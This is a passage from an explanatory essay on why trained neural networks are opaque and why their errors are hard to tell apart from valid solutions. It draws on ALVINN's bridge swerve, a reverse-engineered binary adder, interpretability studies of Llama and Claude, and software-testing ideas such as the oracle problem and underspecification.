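# Opacity and self-programming in deep learning: why errors are hard to find and hard to tell from valid solutions

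## In what sense does a deep learning system program itself?

In deep learning, a computer derives a program's rules from examples, whereas a programmer would once have written them. The program is a neural network, a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. An automatic procedure called training adjusts the weights until the network does well on an objective, a measurable score that the developers have chosen. Most current AI systems, from image classifiers to chatbots, are built this way, and people often say that such a system "programs itself".

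A side effect of the method is what researchers call opacity. Anyone who has a copy of the network can print its weights, but reading them rarely explains why the network gives one output and not another. Opacity matters most when a network does something unexpected, because the developers may be unable to tell whether it has failed or found a good solution they had not thought of.

### A swerve at a bridge

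In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student in robotics at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, was training a computer to steer a Humvee. His system, ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), took in pictures from a camera and put out a steering direction. Pomerleau would drive for a few minutes while the computer paired each picture with his steering, and then he would let the computer take over. This went well until the Humvee approached a bridge and suddenly swerved. He avoided a crash only by grabbing the wheel, as he recalled twenty-five years later in Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*

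In his doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, Pomerleau (1992) worked out what had happened. He had trained the network on about two miles of a four-lane divided highway. It then drove for about four miles, on a stretch with no guardrails and little traffic, before it came to a bridge with concrete barriers along the edge. Throughout the training stretch, grass on the median had appeared as a dark triangle in the upper left corner of the image. The larger the triangle, the further left the vehicle had drifted, and the more it needed to turn right. The grass was therefore an excellent guide to steering, but there was none on the bridge.

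Pomerleau could establish this partly because the network was tiny. The camera picture, shrunk to 30 by 32 pixels, fed 960 numbers into four intermediate units, which fed 30 output units representing steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. Waibel's lecture on the system, *ALVINN*, puts the total at 3,994 weights. Pomerleau drew the weights leading into each intermediate unit as a small picture, with light squares for positive weights and dark squares for negative ones. The large weights were in the upper corners, and the centre and bottom of the image, where most of the road was, had little influence. He also ran the network on 180 test images. On the 32 that showed a guardrail on the left, its average steering error more than doubled.

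His first attempt at a repair made the new networks depend on grass even more. He added random speckle to the training pictures, a standard way to stop a network from relying on accidental details, but the speckle hid the thin lane markings and left only the big patch of grass clearly visible. He succeeded by disturbing whole regions of the picture, mostly towards the upper corners, either recolouring an existing patch or painting in a new one the shape of a passing car. He did this three out of every four times a picture was shown to the network, so grass was no longer a reliable guide. The retrained network relied mainly on the line marking the left edge of the lane. It crossed the same bridge and drove 21.2 miles before a change in the width of the road caused it to fail.

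Pomerleau doubted that a longer training drive with a few bridges in it would have done just as well. Bridges are rare, and a network that follows the grass does a little better on every ordinary mile. Training that minimises the total error can therefore favour such a network even if it gets the bridges badly wrong.

### Training, one weight at a time

Training starts from arbitrary weights. The training code feeds in an example, compares the network's output with the right answer and computes the objective, which in this setting is a measure of error that should be as small as possible (engineers also call it the loss). Then it computes the gradient for each weight: how steeply the error would rise if that weight went up slightly. The update rule, gradient descent, is one line:

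new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

If raising a weight would increase the error, the gradient is positive and training lowers the weight. If raising it would reduce the error, training raises the weight.

The smallest possible case has one weight and one example. Let the model be y = wx, and let the single training pair be (2, 6), meaning that for an input of 2 the right output is 6. Start with w = 1 and a step size of 0.1. The model outputs 2, which is 4 too low, so the squared error is 16. The gradient of the squared error is 2x(wx − y), here 2 × 2 × (2 − 6) = −16. The new weight is 1 − 0.1 × (−16) = 2.6. The next rounds go the same way:

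| Updates so far | w | Output for x = 2 | Squared error | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 16 | −16 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 0.64 | −3.2 |
| 2 | 2.92 | 5.84 | 0.0256 | −0.64 |
| 3 | 2.984 | 5.968 | 0.001 | −0.128 |

Each update removes four fifths of the remaining distance to 3. After a few more rounds, the model in effect multiplies by three, though nobody wrote that instruction.

But the developer wrote y = wx. The rule "add four" fits the pair (2, 6) just as well as "multiply by three", but for an input of 5 it gives 9 instead of 15. Training could not have found "add four", because no value of w expresses it. If the developer had written y = x + b, the same procedure on the same pair would have settled on b = 4. If the developer had allowed both, with y = wx + b, infinitely many combinations of w and b would fit perfectly, and their starting values would determine which one training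 reached. Large networks are in a similar position, which researchers call underspecification. The developer also chose the step size. At 0.3, the first update would overshoot to w = 5.8, and every later one would land further from 3.

The same rule applies to a network with thousands or billions of weights, but there is more to calculate. An algorithm called backpropagation starts from the error at the output and works back through the layers to get the gradient for every weight. In Pomerleau's vehicle, each round of training took about 2.5 seconds. The computer captured a picture and made 14 altered copies, showing the view if the vehicle were up to 0.6 metres to one side or pointed up to six degrees off course. It calculated the correct steering for each copy, added these examples to a store of 200, and trained the network on the whole store once. About a hundred rounds, or four minutes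 of driving, were enough. The copies were necessary because a competent driver stays in the middle of the road and so never shows the network how to recover from a mistake.

Developers test the resulting rule on held-out data, examples that were not used in training. Pomerleau trained three networks on 150 metres of bicycle path and measured their driving over a different 100 metres. The one trained on the raw stream of camera pictures soon ran off the right-hand side, because the training stretch had ended in a long right turn and the most recent pictures had biased the weights towards turning right. The network trained with both the altered copies and the store of older pictures had almost no such bias. The vehicle's average position was 2.7 centimetres right of the centre, with a standard deviation of 14.8 centimetres. The held-out test revealed the first network's fault, but such a test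 would not necessarily have revealed that the grass-following network had learned the wrong rule, because that network would have scored well on another few miles of grassy highway.

### What people still write

Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, named this division of labour "Software 2.0" in a 2017 essay of the same title. Software 1.0 is code that a programmer writes and a compiler translates into a binary, the file the machine runs. In Software 2.0, according to the passage Willison (2022) quotes, the source code is the dataset and the network's rough architecture. Training takes the place of the compiler, and the finished network is the binary.

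The comparison between training and compiling describes the programmers' work well. Full Stack Deep Learning's *Andrej Karpathy (Tesla)* (2019), a set of notes on one of his lectures, describes some programmers labelling data while others maintain the tools around the dataset. The comparison is less accurate about what a compiler does. The rules of a programming language normally determine what the binary must do for any input the programmer's code covers, but a dataset determines the right output only for the examples in it. For other inputs, the output depends on the form of the model, the starting weights and the details of training, as was already true of (2, 6).

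In *Data ex machina*, the data scientist Vicki Boykis argued that the essay gave the computer too much credit. She listed six steps in building a network: collecting data, cleaning it, selecting features, designing the network, training it and evaluating it. She thought the computer could take over only the design and the training. In ALVINN's case it did only the training, because Pomerleau designed the network himself. He also chose the camera and the picture size, wrote the training code, worked out the geometry of the altered copies and picked the two miles of road, but he wrote no instructions about grass.

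When a member of a Canadian House of Commons committee asked the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to explain the "black box problem" in April 2019, he said that people design how deep learning systems learn, but that figuring out what they learn in detail takes much more effort. He objected to the term because every number in the system is open to inspection, and preferred "a complex box". Earlier in the session, he had suggested that companies could reasonably document which data they used, where it came from, how they used it in training, and under what objective, all of which belong to the part people design. In OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), the developers of ChatGPT similarly wrote that they design the rules of training but not the specific behaviours that emerge.

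Karpathy's reason for letting a system program itself was that, for many real problems, collecting examples is much easier than writing the program. ALVINN supports this. Some hand-written road-following programs of the period sorted pixels into road and non-road and then fitted a trapezoid to the road. A track of two wheel ruts with grass between them could make these programs fail, because grass then appears both on and off the road. Pomerleau's network had no built-in model of a road, and it learned to steer by the ruts. The same flexibility let it steer by the median.

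Karpathy has since put more weight on the objective. In a November 2025 restatement quoted by Willison (2025), he says that people specify objectives, and gradient descent searches the space of possible programs for a network that does well on them. Training therefore works best on tasks that a computer can score automatically. But the score differs from the specification, which is what the developers want the system to do, whether or not anyone has written it down. More searching does not close that gap. Pomerleau wanted a vehicle that stays on the road, but his score measured how closely the network's steering matched his own on the pictures he had.

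### Three meanings of the phrase

So far, "programs itself" has meant that training sets the weights of a program whose form stays fixed. People also use the phrase for two other things, and the differences matter when something goes wrong.

In automated search for designs, the structure itself varies. An example from physics is Eureqa, a program that Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson introduced in 2009. As Scientific American described it, Eureqa starts from random combinations of mathematical building blocks such as plus, minus, sine and cosine. It then alters them by trial and error, in a process loosely modelled on evolution, until it has formulas that fit the data. From the motion of a system of pendulums it rediscovered laws of Newtonian mechanics. An engineer can run the same kind of search over the layout of an electronic circuit, with a simulator to score each candidate. AutoML-Zero,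 the subject of Freethink's *New AI improves itself through Darwinian-style evolution*, applies this kind of search to machine-learning algorithms. The result of such a search is a formula, a drawing or a procedure. Lipson pointed out that a Eureqa model usually has about a dozen parameters, against millions in a neural network, so a person can at least read it. But a person may not be able to see why a design works if it is, for example, a strange enough circuit.

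The other is AI agents that write code. A language model, itself a trained network, receives a request in English and produces ordinary source code. *Karpathy* (Trencseni, 2025) summarises a talk in which Karpathy called this Software 3.0, with the English prompt as the new source code. A programmer can read, test and edit the output line by line, but the network that produced it remains as hard to read as any other.

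Recursive self-improvement is the most literal form of self-programming. Der Spiegel (2026) described it as a process in which an AI model programs a more powerful copy of itself, and the copy then does the same. If the copy is a neural network, the model writes training code or chooses data, and gradient descent still produces the weights. The model does not write out the copy's behaviour, just as Pomerleau did not write out ALVINN's. An AI acting as developer would therefore face the same gap between what it wrote and how the resulting system behaves.

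### Where the phrase misleads

For ordinary training, "itself" is the more doubtful half of "program itself". A separate program, which Pomerleau wrote, computed the gradients and changed ALVINN's weights. It could do so only while he was steering, because his steering supplied the right answer for comparison. Bengio's otherwise careful testimony is slightly inaccurate when he says that the systems come up with what they learn "by themselves". Saying that a system programs itself also makes it sound as if nobody caused the swerve at the bridge. The rule about grass followed from the stretch of road and the measure of error that Pomerleau chose, and he got rid of it by changing the training pictures. Still, nobody intended the rule, and it would be harsh to say that he should have foreseen it.

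"Program" is also misleading because the finished network contained no line amounting to "steer by the grass" that an engineer could find and delete. Pomerleau inferred the rule from a pattern spread across hundreds of weights, in a network with fewer than four thousand, and checked it against pictures of guardrails. Even at that scale, he could not explain everything he saw. In another of his networks, one intermediate unit plainly detected the left edge of the road but also had large weights from the far right of the picture, which he called "puzzling".

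## Why can nobody simply read the program that training produces?

Pomerleau could see every weight of his network and still could not explain one of its units. The developers of a current language model can also see every weight, but there are billions of them, and explaining the model is much harder. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, reports that even computer scientists struggle to understand why AI applications give the outputs they do. Size is part of the reason, but even a network with 422 weights is hard to understand, though a patient person can do it.

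### What philosophers mean by opacity

Philosophers were writing about opacity before deep learning was widespread, mostly because of computer simulations. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, defined it relative to a person and a time. A process is epistemically opaque to someone at a given time if they do not then know everything about it that bears on whether to believe its result. It is essentially opaque if human limits prevent them from ever knowing all of this. On the weaker definition, ALVINN's steering was opaque to Pomerleau on the day of the swerve, and much less so once he had drawn the weights and tried the network on pictures of guardrails. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, defends treating opacity as a matter of degree.

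Humphreys thought most processes in computational science were essentially opaque, because the calculations are too fast and too complex for any group of people to reproduce. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, objects that speed is irrelevant. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer runs too fast to follow, yet a programmer can understand it afterwards from the code and logs.

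In a 2016 paper that Creel quotes, Jenna Burrell identified three sources of opacity. A company may keep its system secret, the people examining the system may lack the skill to understand it, or the method itself may be hard to follow, because machine learning optimises over a very large number of dimensions at once and people do not reason that way. Disclosure addresses secrecy and education addresses lack of skill, but neither does much about the method. The trading firm Jane Street came close to isolating this third source with a puzzle. Jane Street's *Can you reverse engineer our neural network* describes how the firm published a network with all its weights and invited people to work out what it did. The network output 0 for almost every input. Its makers knew what it did because they had designed it themselves, but they were unsure whether anyone could work that out from the weights.

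Creel studies the opacity that remains for skilled people with full access, and she divides its opposite, transparency, into three forms. Algorithmic transparency (she also calls it functional) is knowledge of the rule that turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that rule. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, on a particular machine with particular data. An engineer can have any of these without the others. For instance, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a telescope carried by a balloon, and someone who understood the algorithm and the code perfectly would not find that fault in either.

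Run transparency is unusually easy to achieve in neural networks, because a computer can record every number that passes through the network on its way to an output. But Creel argues that having this record is not the same as understanding the network. Someone could follow the responses of thousands of neurons to a picture, right up to the final label, without learning why the network got that picture right or how much each neuron contributed. They would still not know the algorithm, and they couldn't look it up in a design document, because nobody designed it. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, thinks that scientists can often do without this knowledge. Duede nevertheless describes the mathematics of a network as fully open to inspection but "semantically unintelligible", meaning that people can read the formula without being able to say what its parts stand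 for.

### Why the weights do not explain themselves

In the model y = wx, a single weight held the whole rule. In the slightly larger model y = u × v × x, the rule depends on two weights. If this model is trained on the same pair, (2, 6), any two weights whose product is 3 will fit, such as 1 and 3, 6 and 0.5, or −2 and −1.5. Someone who looked only at v could not tell whether the model triples its input, because the effect of v depends on u. In real networks, the effect of each weight depends on a great many others. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights together, and the usual objective does not reward keeping one job in one place, which is why Pomerleau found the grass rule spread over hundreds of weights.

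Whole neurons are the next thing to examine after single weights. A neuron, which Pomerleau called a unit, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed curve called an activation function. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) says that the neurons of language models are typically polysemantic, meaning that each performs many seemingly unrelated functions instead of responding only to, say, dogs or rain. Researchers think this is partly due to superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so cannot give each concept a neuron of its own. The patterns of activity that represent these concepts are called features.

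Three features can share two neurons as follows:

| Feature present | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 1 | 0 |
| Rain | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Tuesday | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later layer can detect which feature is present by comparing the current activity with each row. It multiplies the activity's A value by the row's A value, does the same for B, and adds the two products. Activity that matches a row scores 1 on it and −0.5 on the other two, so the layer gets the right answer if it ignores negative scores. If dogs and rain occur together, the activity is the sum of their rows, (0.5, 0.87). Both features then score 0.5 and Tuesday scores −1, so the layer still detects the right two features, but more weakly. If all three occur together, the rows cancel and the activity is zero, the same as when no feature is present.

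So the arrangement works well as long as few features are present at once, which is usually the case because most concepts are absent from most sentences. But it makes the network hard to read. Neuron A goes up for dogs and down for both rain and Tuesday, so no single label fits it. Reading neuron B as well would help, but only someone who already suspected that there were three patterns would know what to look for. A network with thousands of neurons can hold a great many overlapping patterns.

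The program's size is another obstacle. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small language model whose weights Meta has published, has about eight billion of them. A person reading one weight per second, day and night, would need about 250 years to finish and would still not know what algorithm the weights implement.

### An adding machine with 422 weights

In *Reverse Engineering a Neural Network's Clever Solution to Binary Addition*, the programmer Casey Primozic describes meeting the same problem in a network with about a tenth as many weights as ALVINN. He wanted a small network that could add two 8-bit numbers, which are whole numbers from 0 to 255 written as eight binary digits. The answer also had to fit into eight digits, so sums above 255 wrap round. For example, 75 + 214 is 289, so the right output is 289 − 256 = 33.

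He expected the network to learn something like the adding circuit in an ordinary computer, which adds digit by digit and carries, as schoolchildren do. Such a circuit is made of logic gates, simple components that output 1 or 0 depending on whether their inputs are 1 or 0. He had seen networks use neurons as gates on other problems. But he worried about the carries, because in 11111111 + 00000001 the carry has to travel through all eight places, and he thought there was a good chance that the network would need at least eight layers to pass it along.

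He started with five layers and several thousand weights, and to his surprise the network learned to add almost perfectly on nearly every training run. It kept working as he removed layers and neurons. At the smaller sizes success depended on lucky starting weights, but he got perfect solutions from three layers of 12, 10 and 8 neurons, with 422 weights in total, counting the constant in each neuron.

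This seemed too good to be true, so he suspected a mistake in how he was training the network or checking its outputs. He reviewed the code that generated the examples and the rest of the pipeline, found nothing wrong, and only then examined the weights.

He learned very little from looking at the weights, except that many were close to round values such as 0, 1, 0.5 and −0.25. So he changed the training code to periodically set any weight near a round value to exactly that value, then let gradient descent adjust the rest. After several repetitions, he could see a pattern in the first layer. Within a neuron, the weights doubled from one binary digit to the next, and the series was much the same for both input numbers. In one neuron, their sizes were roughly 0.06, 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 and 1.

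Binary digits are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. If a neuron multiplies the digits of both numbers by weights that double in the same way and adds the results, the total is proportional to the sum of the two numbers. A single neuron can therefore convert separate digits into one continuous quantity and do the addition at the same time. Primozic recognised this technique from electronics. A digital-to-analogue converter, the component that turns stored sound into a signal for a loudspeaker, does it with resistors whose values double from one digit to the next.

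That leaves the job of turning the quantity back into digits. When someone counts upwards in binary, the ones digit goes 0, 1, 0, 1, the twos digit goes 0, 0, 1, 1, and the fours digit stays at 0 for four numbers and at 1 for the next four. Each digit is a wave, with a cycle twice as long as that of the digit below it, and it is 1 in the second half of its cycle. For 75 + 214 = 289, the digits come out like this:

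| Digit worth | Length of its cycle | Position of 289 in the cycle | Half of the cycle | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 256 | 33 | first | 0 |
| 64 | 128 | 33 | first | 0 |
| 32 | 64 | 33 | second | 1 |
| 16 | 32 | 1 | first | 0 |
| 8 | 16 | 1 | first | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | first | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | first | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | second | 1 |

The result is 00100001, which is 33. This method needs no carrying, and sums above 255 wrap around automatically because there is no wave for the digit worth 256. The sum that had worried Primozic, 255 + 1, falls at the start of every wave's cycle and gives eight zeros.

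The waves came from the first layer's activation function, whose curve resembles one cycle of a flattened sine wave. Primozic had designed it for logic, because a single neuron using it can act as any two-input gate. When he plotted the outputs of first-layer neurons against the sum, he saw smooth waves with cycles of 4, 8 and 32. The waves repeated, although the curve itself does not, because many neurons had zero weights on the highest digits and so gave the same outputs whenever the lower digits repeated. The two later layers mostly routed and combined the waves and pushed them towards −1 and 1, which stood for the digits 0 and 1. Where no neuron supplied the wave for a digit, these layers approximated it by adding waves of other lengths.

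Primozic allows that the method may have been a fluke of his architecture, which used an unusual wave-shaped curve. He got much the same solution with an ordinary sine function in the first layer, but a sine function is also a wave, so the test doesn't show whether the solution depends on having one. The wave-shaped curve probably made this solution easy for training to find, much as writing y = wx made it possible to learn "multiply by three" but not "add four", although he had chosen the curve for a different use.

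Primozic could also be confident that the network was right before he knew how it worked. Two 8-bit numbers make only 65,536 ordered pairs, so a computer can check the outputs almost at once, and his code regularly ran a broad check during training. Few real tasks are small enough to check this way. He took far longer to understand the network's method, which he worked out partly by retraining the network into a more legible form and partly because he happened to know about digital-to-analogue converters.

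### Circles inside Llama

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method inside Llama 3.1 8B. When asked, for example, which month comes six months after August, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 into February. Earlier research had found that language models represent the months as points arranged in a circle, so one might have expected the model to start at August and move six steps round.

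The circles that do the adding belong to numbers, not months. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* explains that the model represents a number by its position on several circles at once, and each position gives the remainder after division by some fixed number. For 17, the position is 1 on the circle for 2, 2 on the circle for 5, 7 on the circle for 10, and 17 on the circle for 100. To add, the network handles each circle separately, as if turning the hand of a clock:

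- on the circle for 2, 6 and 8 are both at 0, and 0 + 0 = 0
- on the circle for 5, they are at 1 and 3, and 1 + 3 = 4
- on the circle for 10, they are at 6 and 8, and the hand passes 10 and stops at 4.

These three positions would also fit the number 4, so the network needs larger circles to tell 4 from 14. But 13, 14 and 15 lie close together on a large circle, so the small circles are needed to help separate them. Feucht and colleagues found two neurons that handle only whether a number is odd or even. When they set both neurons to zero, some of the model's probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours. Llama's circles have cycles of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal numbers, whereas Primozic's network read binary digits from waves with cycles of 2, 4 and 8.

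The researchers traced the step to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of the neurons in that layer's main computing block. Setting those 28 to zero cut the model's accuracy on plain addition from 95 to 24 per cent. When they kept the 28 and removed all the others in the block, accuracy fell only to 86 per cent. They also copied internal activity from one question to another. Activity from "6 + 8 =" made the model answer a question about months with February. Activity from the question about August made it complete an unrelated addition with 14 or sometimes, for unclear reasons, 114. When activity was copied from month questions to additions, the model gave the predicted number, or that number plus 100, in over 60 per cent of cases and never answered with a month.

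The same neurons also handle weekdays and hours. One of them responds the same way to "seven hours after 06:00", "seven months after June" and "seventeen hours after 16:00". A researcher who found it while studying times of day might well mistake it for a clock neuron. Goodfire attributes this sharing to the network's limited number of weights, which leads training to favour using the same ones for related tasks. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments did not test it.

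The researchers relied on a good deal of prior knowledge. Kantamneni and Tegmark had already found, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, that three mid-sized language models represent numbers on a helix, a shape that combines circles with a straight line, and add by rotating it. Goodfire says it would not have discovered the module in Llama without such earlier work. The account also has gaps. The researchers had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size to steer the model's answers by moving numbers round them, and they did not study how the model gets from 14 to February.

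### Asking the model how it did it

Because a language model can answer questions, researchers can ask it to describe its own method instead of examining its neurons. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tried this while studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024, adds 36 and 59. To study the addition itself, they used a replacement network, a simpler network trained to imitate part of the model, which breaks the model's activity into features that people can often label. The replacement network gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

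On this prompt, they found two parallel calculations. In the approximate one, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92. In the other, which dealt only with the last digit, a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" led to one for "ends in 5". The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is what Claude answered.

Then they asked Claude how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones, "carried the 1" and added the tens. The researchers repeated their analysis on this longer conversation and found the same features behind the answer 95, so Claude had not switched to the schoolbook method because someone was asking about it. They attributed the mismatch to Claude learning to explain addition separately from learning to add. It learned to explain by imitating explanations that people had written in its training text, whereas training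 shaped its way of adding directly, through the answers it had to produce. Its reply accurately described how people are taught to add. Nothing in the conversation would make a user doubt that Claude had added this way too, since the answer was right and the explanation was sensible.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that such learned strategies "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 illustrates why. It was also active in a table of astronomical measurements and a list of academic citations, which have no obvious connection with each other or with a sum. In the citations, it was active when the model was about to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume numbers go up by one each year from a base year of 1959, so volume 36 belongs to 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers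 swapped in the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as it should if the model was adding. In this case, the feature was performing the same operation in each context, although its uses had looked as unrelated as those of a neuron.

### Brains and ordinary software are opaque too

Nobody can read a surgeon's or a pilot's method from their neurons either, yet people trust them with their lives. People may also be mistaken about how they do mental arithmetic, so Claude's wrong account of itself is perhaps not so strange. Anthropic took its approach partly from neuroscience, but a network is in some ways much easier to study than a brain, because researchers can record everything in it, rerun exactly the same input, and switch off 28 chosen neurons to see what happens.

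The comparison shows that people can reasonably rely on something without understanding its inner workings, but it is less useful to someone who has to interpret unexpected behavior. People have long experience of how other people go wrong. They know that drivers get tired, misjudge distances and look at their phones, and an instructor would not expect a pupil to swerve because the grass had disappeared. When Pomerleau's network failed, he had no such experience to draw on. The network had driven well for miles by a rule that no human driver would have used.

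Ordinary software can also become opaque, even though people wrote every line of it, and Creel gives several examples. Climate models grow over the years as scientists join separate models of oceans, ice, clouds and vegetation, and keep them running together with kludges, local fixes that work but have no basis in theory. The result can be so tangled that nobody can tell which part caused a success or a failure. Mistakes in a program can also go unnoticed for years. Cosmologists working on the Dark Energy Survey found previously unknown coding errors by running the same calculation with two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB, and comparing the results.

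Still, the cosmologists had something definite to find. A conventional program has named parts, and somebody wrote each part for a reason, even if only to stop a crash. An engineer can therefore compare what a part does with what it was meant to do, and call the difference a fault. This can be hard in an old program, where the names may be misleading and the programmers long gone. It is impossible for Llama's 28 neurons, because nobody meant them to do anything. Researchers supplied the description "addition module" afterwards. The philosopher Boge similarly argues that AI is opaque in a way that complex simulations are not. It may be unclear how either one arrives at its output, but with a trained network it may also be unclear what the program has learned.

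Faults in a network can be traced to some extent, however. Llama makes many mistakes about months, mostly when the answer runs past December. Feucht and colleagues took questions that it got wrong, such as which month comes twenty months after October, and copied the model's internal activity on them into its processing of plain addition problems. In 63 per cent of these trials the model then produced the correct sum, which is 30 for the October question. The model had often added correctly and gone wrong later, when turning the sum into a month. In ordinary code, an engineer who had narrowed down a fault that far would read the function responsible.

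Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, tried to fix such errors, using a larger set of questions with gaps of up to 95 months. Llama got every question right when the sum was 12 or less, but only 36.3 per cent overall. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model, raised this to 71.9 per cent when the researchers trained on correct answers, and to 73.3 per cent when they ignored the answers and trained the model only to make its number circles more regular. Both treatments left the circles visibly cleaner, but most of the improvement came from other changes that the training had made. When the researchers copied just the cleaner circles into the original model, its accuracy rose only from 36.3 to 37.3 per cent.

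## What counts as an error when nobody wrote the rules down?

When Llama named the wrong month, anyone who could count through the months could show that it was wrong. Programmers can often check ordinary software in a similar way, because they have a specification to compare it with. *Bug Characterization in Machine Learning-based Systems* (2023) defines a software bug as a problem that makes what the developers built differ from the defined requirements. If a payroll program should deduct 20 per cent but deducts 2, the programmer can point to the requirement and the output, and usually to the faulty line as well.

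Machine learning researchers have adopted this definition almost unchanged. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey of the field, uses "bug" for any difference between a system's existing and required behaviour, whether the fault lies in the data, the learning program or the software framework. This is sensible, but it depends on somebody knowing the required behaviour, and people often turn to machine learning because they cannot write that behaviour down in full.

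Developers instead have a partial description and a set of examples. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) treats the examples as the part of the specification that covers whatever the written requirements leave uncertain. *Identifying Concerns When Specifying Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) credits a similar view to Kästner and concludes from it that a system's learned behaviour can be wrong even if the learning algorithm contains no mistake. For example, ALVINN's vehicle swerved at the bridge even though gradient descent did what Pomerleau had programmed it to do.

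Writing down more rules helps only up to a point. OpenAI publishes a detailed document on how its models should behave. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) asked three language models to judge whether answers from OpenAI's models complied with it, in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. Each question forced a choice between two values. In one, a user wanted a paragraph telling the board that a move to the cloud would definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. Any two judges agreed only about 70 per cent of the time, and the three scored 0.42 on a standard measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Much of the disagreement arose because the judges interpreted the same principles differently. They would probably disagree less about everyday requests, since the researchers sought out hard cases.

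### The oracle problem

In software testing, an oracle is any means of checking whether an output is right. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) traces the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden. The oracle problem is the difficulty of testing a program without an independent way to know the right output.

Elaine Weyuker's classic 1982 paper, *On Testing Non-testable Programs*, calls a program non-testable if it has no oracle (a way to tell whether its output is correct), or if using the oracle would be impractically hard. Some programs have no oracle because people write them to find an answer that nobody has yet. By contrast, Primozic could check his adding network against ordinary addition on every possible input.

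Most systems fall between having a complete oracle and having none. A tester may have a partial oracle, which gives a verdict on only some inputs, or may at least notice that the program has crashed. When nothing else is available, Barr and colleagues write, the last resort is a person, who draws on informal expectations and knowledge of the subject. People are least reliable as oracles when an output is surprising, because they judge it by the expectations it contradicts.

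Barr and colleagues imagine a perfect oracle, the "ground truth", which always gives the right verdict, but they say that nobody can know it except in the most trivial cases. A real oracle is sound if everything it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts everything that is right. An oracle that rejects every output is sound, and one that accepts every output is complete, but neither is useful. In *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, Cem Kaner describes the corresponding mistakes as a miss, where the tester believes that the program passed although it did something wrong, and a false alarm, where the tester believes that it failed although it behaved properly.

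### Five explanations for one alarm

Imagine that a water company trains a network to predict, from sensor recordings, which of its pumps will break down within a month. The network does well on held-out records. One morning it gives pump 14 a 93 per cent chance of breaking down. An engineer goes to inspect the pump and reports that it is in perfect order. There are at least five possible explanations, and each calls for a different response:

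| Explanation | What might have happened | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| A fault in the training code or data | A spreadsheet slipped by one row, so the records list pump 13's breakdowns under pump 14. | Correct the records and retrain |
| An objective that rewards the wrong thing | Training penalised missed breakdowns heavily and false alarms hardly at all, so the network raises the alarm at the slightest doubt. | Change the objective and retrain |
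| A shortcut | Engineers had fitted a new type of sensor to their least reliable pumps, and the network learned to recognise the sensor's faint hum. Pump 14 now has one too. | Collect recordings from reliable pumps with the new sensor |
| An unexpected valid solution | The network picked up a vibration that precedes bearing failure by several weeks, which no engineer knew about. | Replace the bearing |
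| A mistake in the test or reference answer | The engineer inspected pump 41. | Inspect pump 14 |

The company can discover the mix-up over pump 41 without examining the network. The control room staff can't tell the other four explanations apart, because they see only a high number from a network with a good record.

The held-out score doesn't distinguish between them either. If the spreadsheet slipped, the slip affected the held-out records too. If the company computes the score from the same lopsided objective, a network that raises too many alarms will score well. And the new sensors are on the bad pumps in the held-out records too. Looking inside the network might reveal a neuron that responds to a particular frequency, but the engineers would still have to find out whether that frequency came from a sensor or a failing bearing.

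Waiting a month would provide some evidence, if the company could accept the risk. But pumps break down for many reasons, so one breakdown would not show that the network had found a real warning sign. If the company replaces the pump as a precaution, it may never learn whether the alarm was right. More than one explanation can also be true, since a network might use both the sensor's hum and a real sign of wear.

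### Fifty networks with the same score

Even with clean data and a sensible objective, the examples may fit more than one rule, as they did with "add four" and "multiply by three". This is called underspecification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied how much it matters in practice. They call a training process underspecified if it could return many different rules that do about equally well on held-out data.

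One of their simpler examples is a forecast of an epidemic. The model has two unknowns: β, the number of people whom one infectious person infects per day at the start, and D, the number of days for which a person stays infectious. Early in the epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, and the case counts reveal only this difference. Take two invented pairs of values:

- β = 0.3 and D = 10 give a growth rate of 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2
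- β = 0.7 and D = 2 give a growth rate of 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2.

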